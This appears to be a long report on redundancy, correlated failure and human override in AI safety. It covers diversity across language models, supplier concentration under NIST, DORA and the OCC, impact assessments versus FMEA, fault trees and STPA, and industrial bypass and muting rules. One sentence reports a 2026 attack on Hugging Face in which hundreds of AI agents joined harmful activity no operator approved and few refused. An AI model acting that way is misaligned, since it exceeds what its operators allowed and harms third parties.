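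It would be more useful to measure diversity directly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) does this with file compression. Two texts that share a lot of structure compress better together than separately, so the space saved indicates how similar they are. The paper compares 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts this way, correcting for length and the mix of characters, and then looks at the models' mistakes on ten unrelated benchmarks. Pairs of models with less similar answers shared fewer mistakes on all ten, though the relationship was modest. Differences in what the answers meant did not predict fewer shared mistakes once structural similarity was held fixed.

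Tieman and Markou then selected groups of five models for their measured diversity. Under majority voting, these groups gave about 10% fewer wrong answers than other groups of similar ability. That is a useful gain for a test that needs no answer key, but the models are still far from independent. The method also has not been tested on agents, which use tools and act over many steps. Tieman and Markou cite the 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face to show why this matters. Hundreds of AI agents took part in harmful activity that no operator had approved, and few refused, so relying on one agent to stop another would have given little protection.

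### When an imperfect backup still helps

Knight and Leveson found that redundancy reduced failures, but by less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. In their reply to the critics, they reported an average failure rate of 0.0007 for one program and 0.00004 for three programs with a majority vote, an improvement of about 17 times. With independent failures, the rate for three would have been around 0.000001, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated the risk by a factor of almost 40.

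Voting also helped the AI-written programs, reducing average failures per million tests from 387 for one program to 131 for three. More than half of all the single-program failures came from one bad program, which two better ones can outvote. Voting didn't help when two of the three programs made the same mistake. The worst groups of three failed 419 times per million tests, more than the average single program. Meanwhile, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Ron and colleagues conclude that N-version programming with AI is worthwhile. That is fair if a developer can't tell in advance which program is best, but a developer who can may gain more by using that program alone.

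Voting works best when the individual models or programs are reliable and about equally good. In an older experiment that Knight and Leveson cite, single programs failed on 27% of inputs and voting groups of three failed on 20%, although those inputs may have been unusually difficult. In the Colombian test, weaker models outvoted the best one.

Redundancy is more robust when there is a safe response that any channel can trigger. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but this doesn't help in a vote because nobody knows which model to believe. A robot can avoid this problem by stopping whenever any channel reports a person. A legal service could do something similar by sending a question to a lawyer whenever the models disagree. A mistake would then get through only if all the models gave the same wrong answer, which could happen on at most 1.6% of the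 questions.

Letting either network stop the robot's arm causes more false alarms. If each network stops the arm needlessly in 2% of cases, the pair can do so in up to 4%, and frequent stops tempt people to switch the protection off. The factory also has to maintain two systems. A threefold reduction in misses may be worth these drawbacks, but a manager who expects a hundredfold reduction might wrongly use the second network to justify a faster arm.

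### Can a developer prove independence?

For ordinary detectors, tests can at least show whether two networks tend to fail together. If each network misses 1% of people, both should miss the same person in about one of 10,000 realistic test cases if their misses are independent, and in about 31 if the correlation between their misses is 0.3. The cases have to include conditions that could affect both networks, such as steam, glare and unusual postures, because a correlation measured in good light may not hold in fog.

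Testing whether two networks fail independently becomes impractical as the required reliability rises. If each network missed one person in 10,000, independence would imply one joint miss in 100 million cases. To show a rate that low with 95% confidence, the developer would need about 300 million cases without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at the reliability life-critical systems need, experiments can't justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They also find the other arguments for this assumption too weak to take it for granted.

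A developer can instead make shared failures less likely by design, for example by pairing a vision network with a laser scanner. Engineers can then list and test the causes of failure that the two still share.

### Shared suppliers

A supplier can fail for reasons unrelated to its model's accuracy. It can go offline, go bankrupt, withdraw a model or release a faulty update. Suppose a bank uses an AI model to hold suspicious payments until an employee has checked them. If the supplier's service stops, the bank either lets payments through unchecked or holds them all.

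The bank could sign up a second supplier. Suppose each service is unavailable for 0.5% of the year, or about 44 hours. If the outages are independent, both services will be down together for only about 13 minutes a year. But if both run on the same cloud platform, that platform is still a single point of failure. If it accounts for 0.2 of the 0.5 percentage points, both services will be down together for more than 17 hours a year.

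An outage is usually obvious, unlike a wrong answer, so a standby supplier can be a good defence against outages if the bank can switch quickly enough. But it does nothing about the first model's mistakes. Most rules on suppliers are about keeping the service running.

### NIST on third-party failures

The GOVERN 6.2 outcome in NIST's framework is that organisations have plans for failures and other incidents involving high-risk data or AI from outside suppliers. Each organisation decides what counts as high-risk.

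NIST's Playbook also says that organisations "may" adopt policies that include redundancies for third-party functions. One of its suggested actions is weaker, since it is only "consideration of redundancy mechanisms" for vital third-party AI systems. A bank that considered a second supplier and rejected it as too expensive would have followed this suggestion. The other is to verify that incident response plans cover third-party AI.

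Nothing under GOVERN 6.2 calls for the backup to differ from the original, so a bank could buy a second service that resells the first supplier's model. GOVERN 6.1 could help the bank notice this, since the Playbook suggests policies on transparency about suppliers' systems, including their training data. Elsewhere the Playbook suggests documenting upstream and downstream dependencies. But NIST doesn't connect these suggestions to the choice of a backup, so the bank would have to decide on its own to compare the two services.

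### The EU's rules for banks

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. It covers digital services in general and has no special rules for AI models, but its broad definition of such services will usually include a model that a bank uses over the internet.

DORA addresses concentration risk, the danger of depending too much on one supplier. Before a firm signs a contract for a service that supports a critical or important function, it must assess whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already has contracts for such functions with the same supplier or closely connected ones. It must also weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using different suppliers. If the supplier can subcontract, the firm must consider whether a long chain of subcontractors would make the service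 hard to monitor. A bank that made these checks properly would probably find that its two fraud services ran on the same cloud.

DORA sets no limit on concentration, so the bank may still choose a single supplier after the assessment. But the bank must have an exit strategy for critical services, with alternatives identified and a plan for moving to them. This protects the bank if a supplier closes or becomes unacceptable, though it helps less in a sudden outage because a planned migration can take months.

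DORA requires all but the smallest firms to maintain redundant computing capacity adequate for their business needs. Central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, must also have a second processing site far enough away to have a distinct risk profile, so that one event doesn't disable both. This rule requires independence as well as redundancy, but it concerns buildings and computers rather than models. If a firm ran the same fraud model at two distant sites, one copy could keep running after a flood at the other site, but both copies would miss the same fraud.

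Individual firms can't solve the problem if the whole industry relies on the same few suppliers. DORA therefore lets European supervisors designate critical suppliers and oversee them directly. In November 2025 they designated the first 19, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Supervision may make a shared supplier less likely to fail, but it does not give banks an alternative if that supplier fails.

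### The American framework for bank examiners

The OCC, a US bank regulator, has a November 2026 framework for examiners that covers similar topics without imposing duties. Its 16 components, grouped into six pillars, include one on third-party and vendor risk and one on operational resilience. The resilience pillar concerns a bank's ability to detect, contain and recover from AI failures "while continuing critical business processes". Vendor risk comes under a different pillar, assurance, which concerns evidence that controls keep working.

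The framework's main principle is that controls "could" become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow. Higher-consequence uses "may warrant" more independent validation and stronger resilience measures. In the framework's example, a simple program that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts. By the same reasoning, a backup would be more important for the payment-screening model than for a chatbot that summarises meetings.

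In Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC framework's resilience component covers fallback processes, and a bank's internal reports may include concentrations. An examiner could therefore ask a bank what happens if its only AI supplier goes down, or how many of its important systems depend on one model. But Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) says that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and that they are not expected to use it to assess themselves. Other banking rules could still apply to a bank with one supplier and no fallback.

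### Which documents ask for more than a backup?

| Document | On backups | On diversity or independence |
|---|---|---|
| NIST Playbook, GOVERN 6.2 | Redundancies "may" be included, and the suggested action is to consider them | Nothing |
| NIST Playbook, MANAGE 2.4 | Shutdown protocols "can" involve backup systems | Nothing |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | Robustness "may" be achieved through redundancy, including backup plans | Nothing |
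| OCC framework (2026) | Fallback processes, which banks "may" document and test | Independent validation, but no diverse backup in the six pillars |
| DORA | Redundant capacity and exit strategies required | Firms must weigh using different suppliers, and securities depositories need a site with a distinct risk profile |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Describes backups, supervisors and combinations of models | Describes a backup without AI, for information only |

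Of the documents written specifically for AI, only TR 5469 describes a backup that differs in kind from the model it protects. Binding requirements for independence come from outside these documents. DORA requires independence for the sites of securities depositories, and a contract or law can require it by referring to IEC 61508 or ISO 26262, because both standards give credit for combining two elements only if the developer shows that they are sufficiently independent. A developer who wants that credit for two neural networks would need measurements of how often they fail together, since showing that they come from different companies is not enough.

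## What must an impact assessment cover?

The main AI laws and standards don't require impact assessments to cover the failure of each safeguard, so a company could complete any of these assessments without noticing a single point of failure. Impact assessments focus on the people an AI system could affect. A hazard analysis examines the failures that lead to harm, so it is much better at finding single points of failure, though it finds only those the analysts think of.

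### Article 27 of the AI Act

Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from some deployers of high-risk AI. They are public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to score people's credit or to price life and health insurance. They must complete the assessment before first using the system and send the results to the market surveillance authority. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, a page with the legal text, lists six required contents:

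- how the deployer will use the system
- for how long and how often
- which people and groups it is likely to affect
- the specific risks of harm to them
- how human oversight works
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including how people can complain

The required list of risks covers harms but not their technical causes. For example, a city that uses AI to decide who gets emergency housing would have to consider the risk of wrongly rejecting a homeless family and describe how a caseworker checks rejections, but it wouldn't have to work out what happens when the only caseworker is ill.

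Article 27 also exempts AI used in critical infrastructure, so the water company doesn't have to assess its contamination detector, even if a city owns the company. The factory with the palletising robot doesn't have to do an assessment either, because it provides no public service. The detector's provider still has to manage risks under Article 9, and that process is closer to a hazard analysis than the Article 27 assessment is.

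Some companies wanted the EU to drop the assessment when it amended the Act in 2026. ECNL's *AI Omnibus*, a commentary from a European civil-society group, welcomes the decision to keep it. Deployers may now refer to their data protection assessment, but they must still assess the effects on fundamental rights. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, this duty and the other high-risk rules take effect in December 2027 and will apply to systems already on the market only if someone substantially modifies those systems after that date. AI intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

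### ISO/IEC and NIST

A company that wants to conform to ISO/IEC 42001 must assess the impact of its AI systems at planned intervals and when it proposes significant changes. *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an article from the privacy association IAPP, says the assessment must cover possible consequences for individuals and society. The company must consider deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse. Failures fit more naturally in the separate risk assessment that the standard requires. In its comparison table, NIST matches the outcome on failing safely to that risk assessment, not to the impact assessment.

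ISO/IEC 42005 is voluntary guidance for impact assessments. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system impact assessment* (2025), leaves the timing to each organisation. It recommends covering the system's purpose, data, models, deployment environment, affected people, benefits and harms, and includes a clause on AI system failures. An organisation that followed this guidance would consider what happens if the robot's network misses a worker, but might not consider a relay whose contacts weld together.

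The organisation also decides how much of the system to assess. The draft allows it to assess only a component with functions that people use directly. Such an assessment could leave out a relay in a cabinet, which people don't use directly. NIST's *Crosswalk ISO/IEC 42005 Information technology*, which compares an earlier draft with NIST's framework, lists no matching clause for the risks of components and outside suppliers, or for the MANAGE function, which includes switching off a system.

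NIST's framework puts most of the impact assessment in its voluntary MAP function. NIST expects organisations to use the results to decide initially whether to go ahead, and to keep the results up to date. Organisations document the system's intended uses and knowledge limits, the costs of errors, and the likelihood and size of each impact. Under MAP 4.2, they also document the internal risk controls for each component. This could help because a list of the robot's controls would show only one relay, but MAP 4.2 doesn't require anyone to ask what happens if that relay fails. MEASURE 1.2 adds regular checks of how effective the existing controls are, but doesn't specify which failures to test.

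### US federal agencies

M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, sets firmer rules for federal agencies. An agency must complete an impact assessment before it deploys high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with significant effects on matters such as rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI is high-impact if it moves robots or industrial equipment capable of seriously injuring people. If the US Mint bought the palletising robot to move coins, the Mint would probably need to complete an assessment before deploying it.

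The Mint would have to document the robot's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data and the capability of its model, its effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone at the agency who had not worked on the robot would review the assessment, and an official would sign to accept the risk. The reviewer might notice the single relay, but no required item specifically covers equipment failure.

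The memorandum addresses failure in its human oversight requirements instead. Agencies must ensure that the AI has an appropriate fail-safe that minimises the risk of significant harm, but only "when practicable" and consistent with their existing practices. A relay that cuts power when the "all clear" signal stops would probably qualify as a fail-safe, even though it would not protect against a false "all clear". According to a footnote, an AI safety mechanism may have to act immediately, which would make it impractical for a person to approve each activation.

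An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, but must recertify each waiver every year. Without a waiver, an agency that doesn't follow the minimum practices must safely stop using the AI. Intelligence agencies are exempt, as are limited pilot projects that meet certain conditions.

Agencies had until April 2026 to document that they follow these practices. The memorandum appears to still be in force. The September 2026 order that renamed AI "super intelligence" did not displace it, because the order exempts existing rules.

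| Assessment | Who must do it | When | Must it examine failed safeguards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, some lenders and insurers | Before first use | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Organisations that claim conformity | At planned intervals and when proposing significant changes | Not specifically |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Nobody | The organisation decides | No, but it has advice on AI failures |
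| NIST, MAP function | Nobody | Before the decision to go ahead, then repeatedly | No, but organisations list their controls |
| M-25-21 | US federal agencies | Before deploying high-impact AI | No, but a separate rule covers fail-safes |

### Three kinds of hazard analysis

The risk assessment required by the EU's Machinery Regulation is the study most likely to find the robot's weak points. The manufacturer must carry out this assessment and design the control system so that a fault in its hardware or logic does not lead to a hazardous situation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act. As Orrick explains, fewer of the AI Act's duties now apply to AI in machinery, so the robot's maker will rely mainly on the machinery rules.

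The law lets the manufacturer choose the method. Suppose the robot has a camera and a laser scanner that can each stop the arm, but both do so by switching the same relay.

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the ways each part of a system can fail and trace the effects through the system. They also use FMEA to calculate the safe failure fraction in IEC 61508.

| Part | Failure | Effect | Can something else stop the arm? |
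|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Grease covers the lens | The network can't see people | Yes, the scanner |
| Network | It misses a crouching worker | The camera channel reports "all clear" | Yes, the scanner |
| Scanner | Its mirror jams | It can't measure distances properly | Yes, the camera |
| Relay | Its contacts weld together | The motors keep their power | No |

The relay is easy to identify as a single point of failure. But FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss the possibility that steam stops both devices from sensing at the same time.

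A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards. Let R stand for a welded relay, C for a blind camera, N for a miss by the network and S for a failed scanner. The arm fails to stop for a person if the relay welds, or if the scanner fails together with either the camera or the network. If + means "or" and × means "and", then

arm fails to stop = R + (C + N) × S = R + C×S + N×S

Each term is a minimal cut set, the smallest combination of failures that is enough to cause the accident. A term with only one letter is a single point of failure. Now let V be steam that blinds both devices:

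arm fails to stop = R + (C + N + V) × (S + V) = R + V + C×S + N×S

The other terms with V drop out because steam alone is enough to cause the failure. Suppose that when a person comes too close, the chance of a welded relay is 1 in 10,000 and the chance of steam is 5 in 10,000. The camera channel fails for other reasons in 1 case in 100 and the scanner in 1 in 1,000, independently. The arm then fails to stop in about 6.1 of 10,000 cases, and steam causes most of these failures. An engineer who forgot about steam would calculate 1.1 in 10,000.

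Both methods are among the techniques for random hardware failures that Khlaaf considers unsuitable for AI. FMEA also looks for defects in components and can miss problems that arise from the system as a whole. Khlaaf's objection is a good reason to distrust the failure probabilities, since the network's miss rate depends on who walks past and how they are standing. It is a weaker reason to distrust the tree's structure, because R is a single point of failure whatever its probability.

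Engineers can also apply FMEA to a process. The methods in TR 5469, the technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards republished, include a process FMEA for training a model before use. One possible failure is that the people labelling the training pictures mark crouching workers as pallets.

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that Leveson developed at MIT, looks at how a system is controlled. Analysts first identify the losses and hazards, then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part. They check how each command could be unsafe, even if nothing has broken, and then look for causes. For the robot's stop command, they might find the following:

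| Problem with the stop command | Example |
|---|---|
| It does not come when needed | The network misses a crouching worker |
| It comes when not needed | Shadows keep stopping the line, so a technician switches the vision system off |
| It comes too late | A visitor runs towards the arm at four metres per second |
| It ends too soon | A worker bends down behind a pallet and the arm restarts |

STPA can therefore reveal a bad assumption that a parts list would miss, such as the two-metre stopping distance. But it doesn't give probabilities, and it shows less directly than a fault tree how many failures it takes to injure someone, so a maker could reasonably use both.

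### Why no hazard analysis is complete

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) argues that nobody can verify before deployment that an analysis has identified every failure that could cause harm. Five experienced engineers would draw five different fault trees for the same system, because they would break it down differently, go into different levels of detail and draw on different experience. Siddique considers such disagreement legitimate. Severity ratings are also hard to check, because the right rating depends on where people use the machine. An unexpected arm movement is less dangerous in a supervised factory cell than in the home of someone with dementia.

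Safety teams increasingly use language models to draft these analyses. Siddique cites a study in which about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 wrote for STPA needed expert correction. Current models are far more capable, but Siddique is mainly concerned with how people use them. Engineers who read the AI's list first may spend their time checking it instead of looking for what it left out, and may doubt themselves when they find a hazard that isn't on it.

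Suppose an engineer working alone would find 70% of the hazards and an AI would find 50%. If they work separately and their misses are independent, they find 85% together. If the engineer instead starts from the AI's list and finds only 40% of the hazards missing from it, the total is 70%, the same as the engineer would find alone. If the engineer finds less than 40% of the missing hazards, the total is lower than if the engineer had worked alone.

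Two detection channels have the same problem when one check influences the other. Siddique suggests either doing separate analyses that a lead engineer then combines, or asking the AI to look for gaps only after the engineer has finished. The theory draws on research about automation in other fields, and Siddique estimated rather than measured that engineers spend 60% to 70% of their effort checking the AI's output.

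### An impact assessment of the robot

An impact assessment starts with the people near the robot, such as operators, cleaners, temporary workers and visitors. It can reveal problems that don't appear in a fault tree. For example, the camera films employees all day, and a manager could use the footage to time their breaks.

An impact assessment can also show that the protection works less well for some people than for others. Suppose 2% of the people who enter the area use wheelchairs, and the network misses 20% of them but only 0.6% of everyone else. The overall miss rate is still about 1%, so the network could pass a test based on the average.

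| Problem | FMEA | Fault tree | STPA | Impact assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both devices switch one relay | Yes | Yes | Possibly | Unlikely |
| Steam blinds both devices | Unlikely | If analysts include it | Possibly | Unlikely |
| The stopping distance is too short for a runner | Unlikely | If analysts include it | Yes | Possibly |
| The network misses more wheelchair users | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possibly | Yes |
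| Managers misuse the pictures | No | No | Unlikely | Yes |

### When does a change require a new study?

An impact assessment can become outdated if someone removes a backup or switches off a safety function. Rules differ on whether anyone must then repeat the assessment.

In the AI Act, a substantial modification is a change made after a system goes on the market or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in its original conformity assessment. The change must also affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. A substantially modified high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment, and a deployer that makes such a change takes on the provider's duties.

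If the water detector's provider relied on the old alarm to show that the system was robust enough, removing the alarm would probably be a substantial modification. Otherwise, the company could argue that removing it leaves the AI system unchanged. Switching the detector off for an afternoon is probably not a modification at all.

The definition of "substantial modification" matters more now that the high-risk rules cover older systems only after such a change. A company with an older detector has a reason to avoid any change that might count as one, which could include adding a second channel.

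For the robot, the Machinery Regulation's own definition covers unplanned changes that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, but only if they also require certain extra protection, such as a new protective device that involves changing the safety control system. Removing the scanner would probably count, because the factory would need another protective device in its place.

IEC 61508 has a broader trigger, requiring an impact analysis before any modification to a safety-related system. This analysis covers how the change would affect functional safety and includes a hazard and risk analysis. If the change affects safety, the engineers must return to the appropriate earlier stage of development and repeat the work from there. In the earlier chemical plant example with a beta factor of 10%, removing one of the two channels lowers the system from SIL 3 to SIL 2. An impact analysis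 should reveal this before anybody removes the channel.

| Rule | Removing a backup | Switching off a safety function |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, substantial modification | Yes, if it affects compliance | Possibly if permanent, probably not if brief |
| AI Act, Article 27 | Update if a required element, such as the risks, has changed | Same |
| Machinery Regulation | Probably | Probably if permanent |
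| IEC 61508 | Yes | Yes if permanent, while operating procedures cover a temporary bypass |
| M-25-21 | Yes, if it makes earlier evaluations misleading | Same |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Consider reassessment if performance or the operating environment changes | Same |

NIST's advice to study the consequences of deactivating an AI system could also bring a missing backup to light, but it is voluntary.

### Combining the two kinds of study

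In 2026 the EU took two steps towards combining assessments, though neither directly joins an impact assessment to a hazard analysis. One links the fundamental rights assessment to the data protection assessment, both of which study effects on people. Under the other, Orrick reports, the Commission must ask for technical standards that cover both the AI Act and existing product laws. Such a standard could put AI risks and conventional hazards into one procedure, but it would not necessarily include effects on rights.

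ISO/IEC 42005 has an annex on aligning an impact assessment with other assessments. The final draft's list of abbreviations includes six kinds of assessment (business, environmental, financial, human rights, privacy and security), none of which is a hazard analysis.

Khlaaf's more direct proposal in 2023 was to define the conditions in which an AI system should operate and then rate social as well as physical harms by severity and likelihood. In one example, a language model's biased output is a hazard of "critical" severity with a likelihood between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10. This puts discrimination and injuries in the same table, although the likelihood of social harms is hard to estimate.

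Developers can already connect the two studies by using the harms from an impact assessment as the starting points for fault trees. ISO/IEC 42001 supports this approach by requiring a company to consider the results of its impact assessment in its risk assessment. For the robot, engineers could draw a separate tree for wheelchair users and replace the camera channel's average failure rate of 1% with the 20% rate for that group. The chance that the arm fails to stop would then be about 8 in 10,000 for wheelchair users, compared with about 6 in 10,000 overall.

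## When may a human override the AI or its safety functions?

Under the EU AI Act, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must generally be able to disregard or reverse its output. Industrial standards are much stricter about switching off a protection. They require authorisation, a time limit and another way to reduce the risk in the meantime. The two sets of rules can conflict when the AI is the protection. Both sets also often rely on a person as a safeguard, but people are bad at noticing when an automated system has failed.

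### Overruling the AI

Article 14 of the AI Act covers human oversight. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page with the legal text, lists what the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
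- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

The water company's operators would therefore need a way to reopen the valve after the AI system has closed it. Reopening it is useful after a false alarm but dangerous if the detector was right. Article 14 does not distinguish between an override that closes the valve and one that opens it.

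A provider could make reopening the valve, the more dangerous action, harder than closing it. Any operator could close it with one button, but reopening it would require a clean laboratory sample. Article 14 gives this design some support because oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health and safety. However, a strict reading could require that operators be able to reverse an output "in any particular situation", including at night when the laboratory is closed. The design would be easier to defend if a senior manager could approve reopening without a sample.

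The stop procedure raises a similar problem, because switching off the detector also removes the town's protection. The button would have to close the valve or transfer detection to the old alarm to leave the system in a safe state.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For the water detector, it might build in the valve lock and specify that a trained operator must be on duty. Under Article 26(2), the deployer must assign oversight to people with competence, training and authority, according to Compliance Kit's short practical guide, *Human Oversight (Article 14 EU AI Act)*. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) sets a general minimum number of people, so a company can rely on one operator per shift, who is then a single point of failure.

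### Two people to confirm a match

The exception is remote biometric identification, or recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. This is a rare case of an AI law requiring redundancy, here in the people who check the match.

Either person can block action by refusing to confirm a match, just as either of the robot's two channels can stop the arm. When a match is doubtful, doing nothing is the safe response.

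Suppose a stadium lawfully uses face recognition to spot banned fans, and two people check each match. Each checker wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes were independent, both would confirm 1% of false matches. With a correlation of 0.3, the share rises to 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 3.7%. Some correlation is likely because both people look at the same picture, and the system selects faces that resemble each other. Checking separately helps, since a second checker who knows the first one's verdict may agree with it.

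The second check can also cause more correct matches to be rejected. If each checker wrongly rejects 5% of correct matches, the pair can reject up to 10%. Neither checker sees the people whom the system failed to match.

The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if two checks are disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception because police and border guards are among the most likely users of these systems, and a mistake can lead to an arrest.

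### Handing over control

Article 14 contains no procedure for taking over a running system. ISO/IEC's technical specification *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (TS 8200, 2024) covers this in more detail. It sets two conditions for controllability: the system must show a controller enough of its state for the controller to control it, and it must accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

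TS 8200 describes a transfer of control as a handover of "control points", such as switches, in which one controller disengages and another engages. If a self-driving car releases the brakes before the driver has taken them over, nobody is in control for a moment. Engagement can include a confirmation, which would help prevent this. The definition also separates taking control from using it, so a driver who has accepted the wheel may not have started to brake.

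The specification has clauses on uncertainty during a transfer and on the time and other resources a transfer takes. ISO/IEC says a transfer should ideally happen within reasonable limits and with minimal interruption to both sides. For a safety function, the useful limit is one that lets the transfer finish before anyone gets hurt.

In TS 8200, the controller can be a human or "another external agent", so a system can be controllable by its definition even if only another program can stop it. TS 8200 also defines a safe state as one that does not involve or lead to unwanted consequences or a loss of control. If the robot's computer crashes and the fail-safe relay stops the arm, a safety engineer would usually call this safe, but it might not qualify under TS 8200 because the computer no longer responds to instructions.

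### Bypassing a protection

IEC 61511 applies the principles of IEC 61508 to chemical plants, refineries and similar facilities. Technicians there sometimes bypass a safety function to test or repair a sensor while the plant keeps running.

In *A bypass by any name is risky*, a white paper from a company that sells bypass software, Elliott quotes the main conditions for using a bypass. The plant may keep running with a device in bypass only if a hazard analysis has determined that compensating measures are in place and reduce the risk enough. These measures are planned and temporary, such as a second sensor or a person watching a gauge. Locks, passwords or similar means must prevent unauthorised use of the bypass. Designers must also minimise the need to bypass the system while hazards are present.

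Instrumentation Tools' *Safety Bypass and Override* quotes other clauses, under which every bypass needs authorisation, a visible indication and a log entry. Alarms and manual shutdown should also remain available, so an operator can still see that the pressure is rising and stop the plant by hand.

An engineer can get the same effect as a bypass by "forcing" an input, for example by fixing a pressure reading at 50% whatever the sensor measures. The standard does not allow this while the safety system is in service unless procedures and access controls are also in place.

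The plant must also set the longest time a bypass may last. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and has long served on the American committee for the standard, recommends taking the limit from the plant's reliability calculation. Many calculations assume that a repair takes 72 hours. Marszal traces this number to devices that fail at 5:30 on a Friday afternoon and must wait for Monday's day shift.

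In the earlier chemical plant example, a single channel has an 8.8 × 10⁻³ probability of failing when needed. It is certain to fail during a bypass, so a 72-hour bypass with no replacement adds 72/8,760, or 8.2 × 10⁻³, to the year's average probability of failure. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, puts the risk reduction from a basic alarm with an operator's response at a factor of up to 10. If an operator takes over from the channel and misses one demand in 10, the bypass therefore adds only 8.2 × 10⁻⁴.

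| Arrangement | Probability of failure when needed | Level by this measure |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass | 8.8 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2 |
| 72-hour bypass with no replacement | 1.7 × 10⁻² | SIL 1 |
| 72-hour bypass with an operator | 9.6 × 10⁻³ | SIL 2, barely |

The channel would drop below SIL 2 after about 11 hours of bypass a year with no replacement, or about 109 hours with the operator as the replacement.

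These are yearly averages, and the risk during the bypass is much higher. For three days, the plant depends on the operator to do a job that the channel normally does more reliably. Marszal recommends giving the operator written instructions on what to watch, when to act and what to do. Plant staff also have to check that a human can realistically respond before the accident happens. An operator does not count as a compensating measure if dangerous pressure builds in five seconds.

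IEC 61511 does not apply to the palletising robot. If it did, the technician who switched off the vision system because of shadows would have needed permission, a deadline and a log entry. Someone would also have had to fence off the arm, slow it down or protect people in another way.

### Muting

Some machines automatically suspend a safety function during normal operation. For example, a light curtain is a row of light beams that stops a robot arm when something interrupts them. If it guards the opening where full pallets leave the robot's area, every pallet would otherwise stop the arm, so sensors recognise each pallet and suspend the curtain while it passes.

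This is called muting. ISO 13849, as quoted in *Functional safety*, a page from the sensor maker SICK, defines it as a "temporary automatic suspension of a safety function" by the safety-related control system. An operator who tapes over a sensor is not muting, because that is neither automatic nor part of the safety design. ISO 13849 also requires other means of keeping conditions safe during muting. For example, the pallet may fill the opening so that nobody can squeeze past.

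A manual from the equipment maker ABB quotes more detailed conditions. The signals from the muting sensors should be present throughout muting. If they are not, a wrong sequence or the end of a preset time must lock the machine or prevent a restart. These conditions protect against a person accidentally tripping one sensor and against a stuck sensor leaving the curtain off.

If a pallet gets stuck in the light curtain, someone has to move it while the curtain is still interrupted. PLCnext, another manufacturer's manual, calls the function for this an "override". The control must be next to an emergency stop, in a place with a full view of the area. The override ends automatically when the area is clear, a set time has passed or an error occurs.

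A neural network could replace the muting sensors and decide whether an object is a pallet or a person. If it misclassified a person as a pallet even once, it would switch off the light curtain as that person walked through. The network would belong to usage level A1 in TR 5469, even if its maker described it as a productivity feature.

### The emergency stop

An emergency stop lets a person override the machine for safety, so the standards make it easy to use. According to *EN ISO 13850:2015*, iTeh Standards' summary of the current standard, a single human action must be enough to trigger it. Under the older edition (ISO, 1996), no start command may take effect until someone has reset the emergency stop.

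The 1996 edition also bans using an emergency stop "as a substitute for safeguarding measures" and recommends designing it as a backup. The current edition treats it as complementary to other protective measures.

In the robot example, a button can't replace the camera because it works only if the supervisor is watching and reacts in time. Suppose the supervisor needs one second to notice a worker and press the button, and the arm needs another second to halt. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.2 metres in that time, more than the two metres at which the camera would have triggered a stop.

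The AI Act has no equally clear ban on using its stop button as a substitute for good design. Under Article 14, human oversight should address in particular the risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are applied. This suggests that oversight should add to good design, and Article 9 supports that reading by putting design measures first. But the Act leaves the provider to decide how much of the remaining risk a person can handle.

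### Do AI frameworks limit bypasses?

The general AI frameworks appear to have no equivalent to the bypass rules in IEC 61511. NIST's MANAGE 2.4, for example, calls for a way to deactivate an AI system but not for a replacement while it is off. The yearly waivers in M-25-21, the memorandum for US federal agencies, come closest, but they suspend a legal requirement rather than a particular safety device.

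| Question | Bypass under IEC 61511 | Muting under ISO 13849 and related rules | Override under AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what does it? | Authorised staff | The safety control system | The people assigned to oversight |
| Is there a time limit? | Yes | Yes, if the signals are not continuous | No |
| Must something else reduce the risk? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Is there a record or signal? | Log and indication | Indicator in some applications | No specific requirement |

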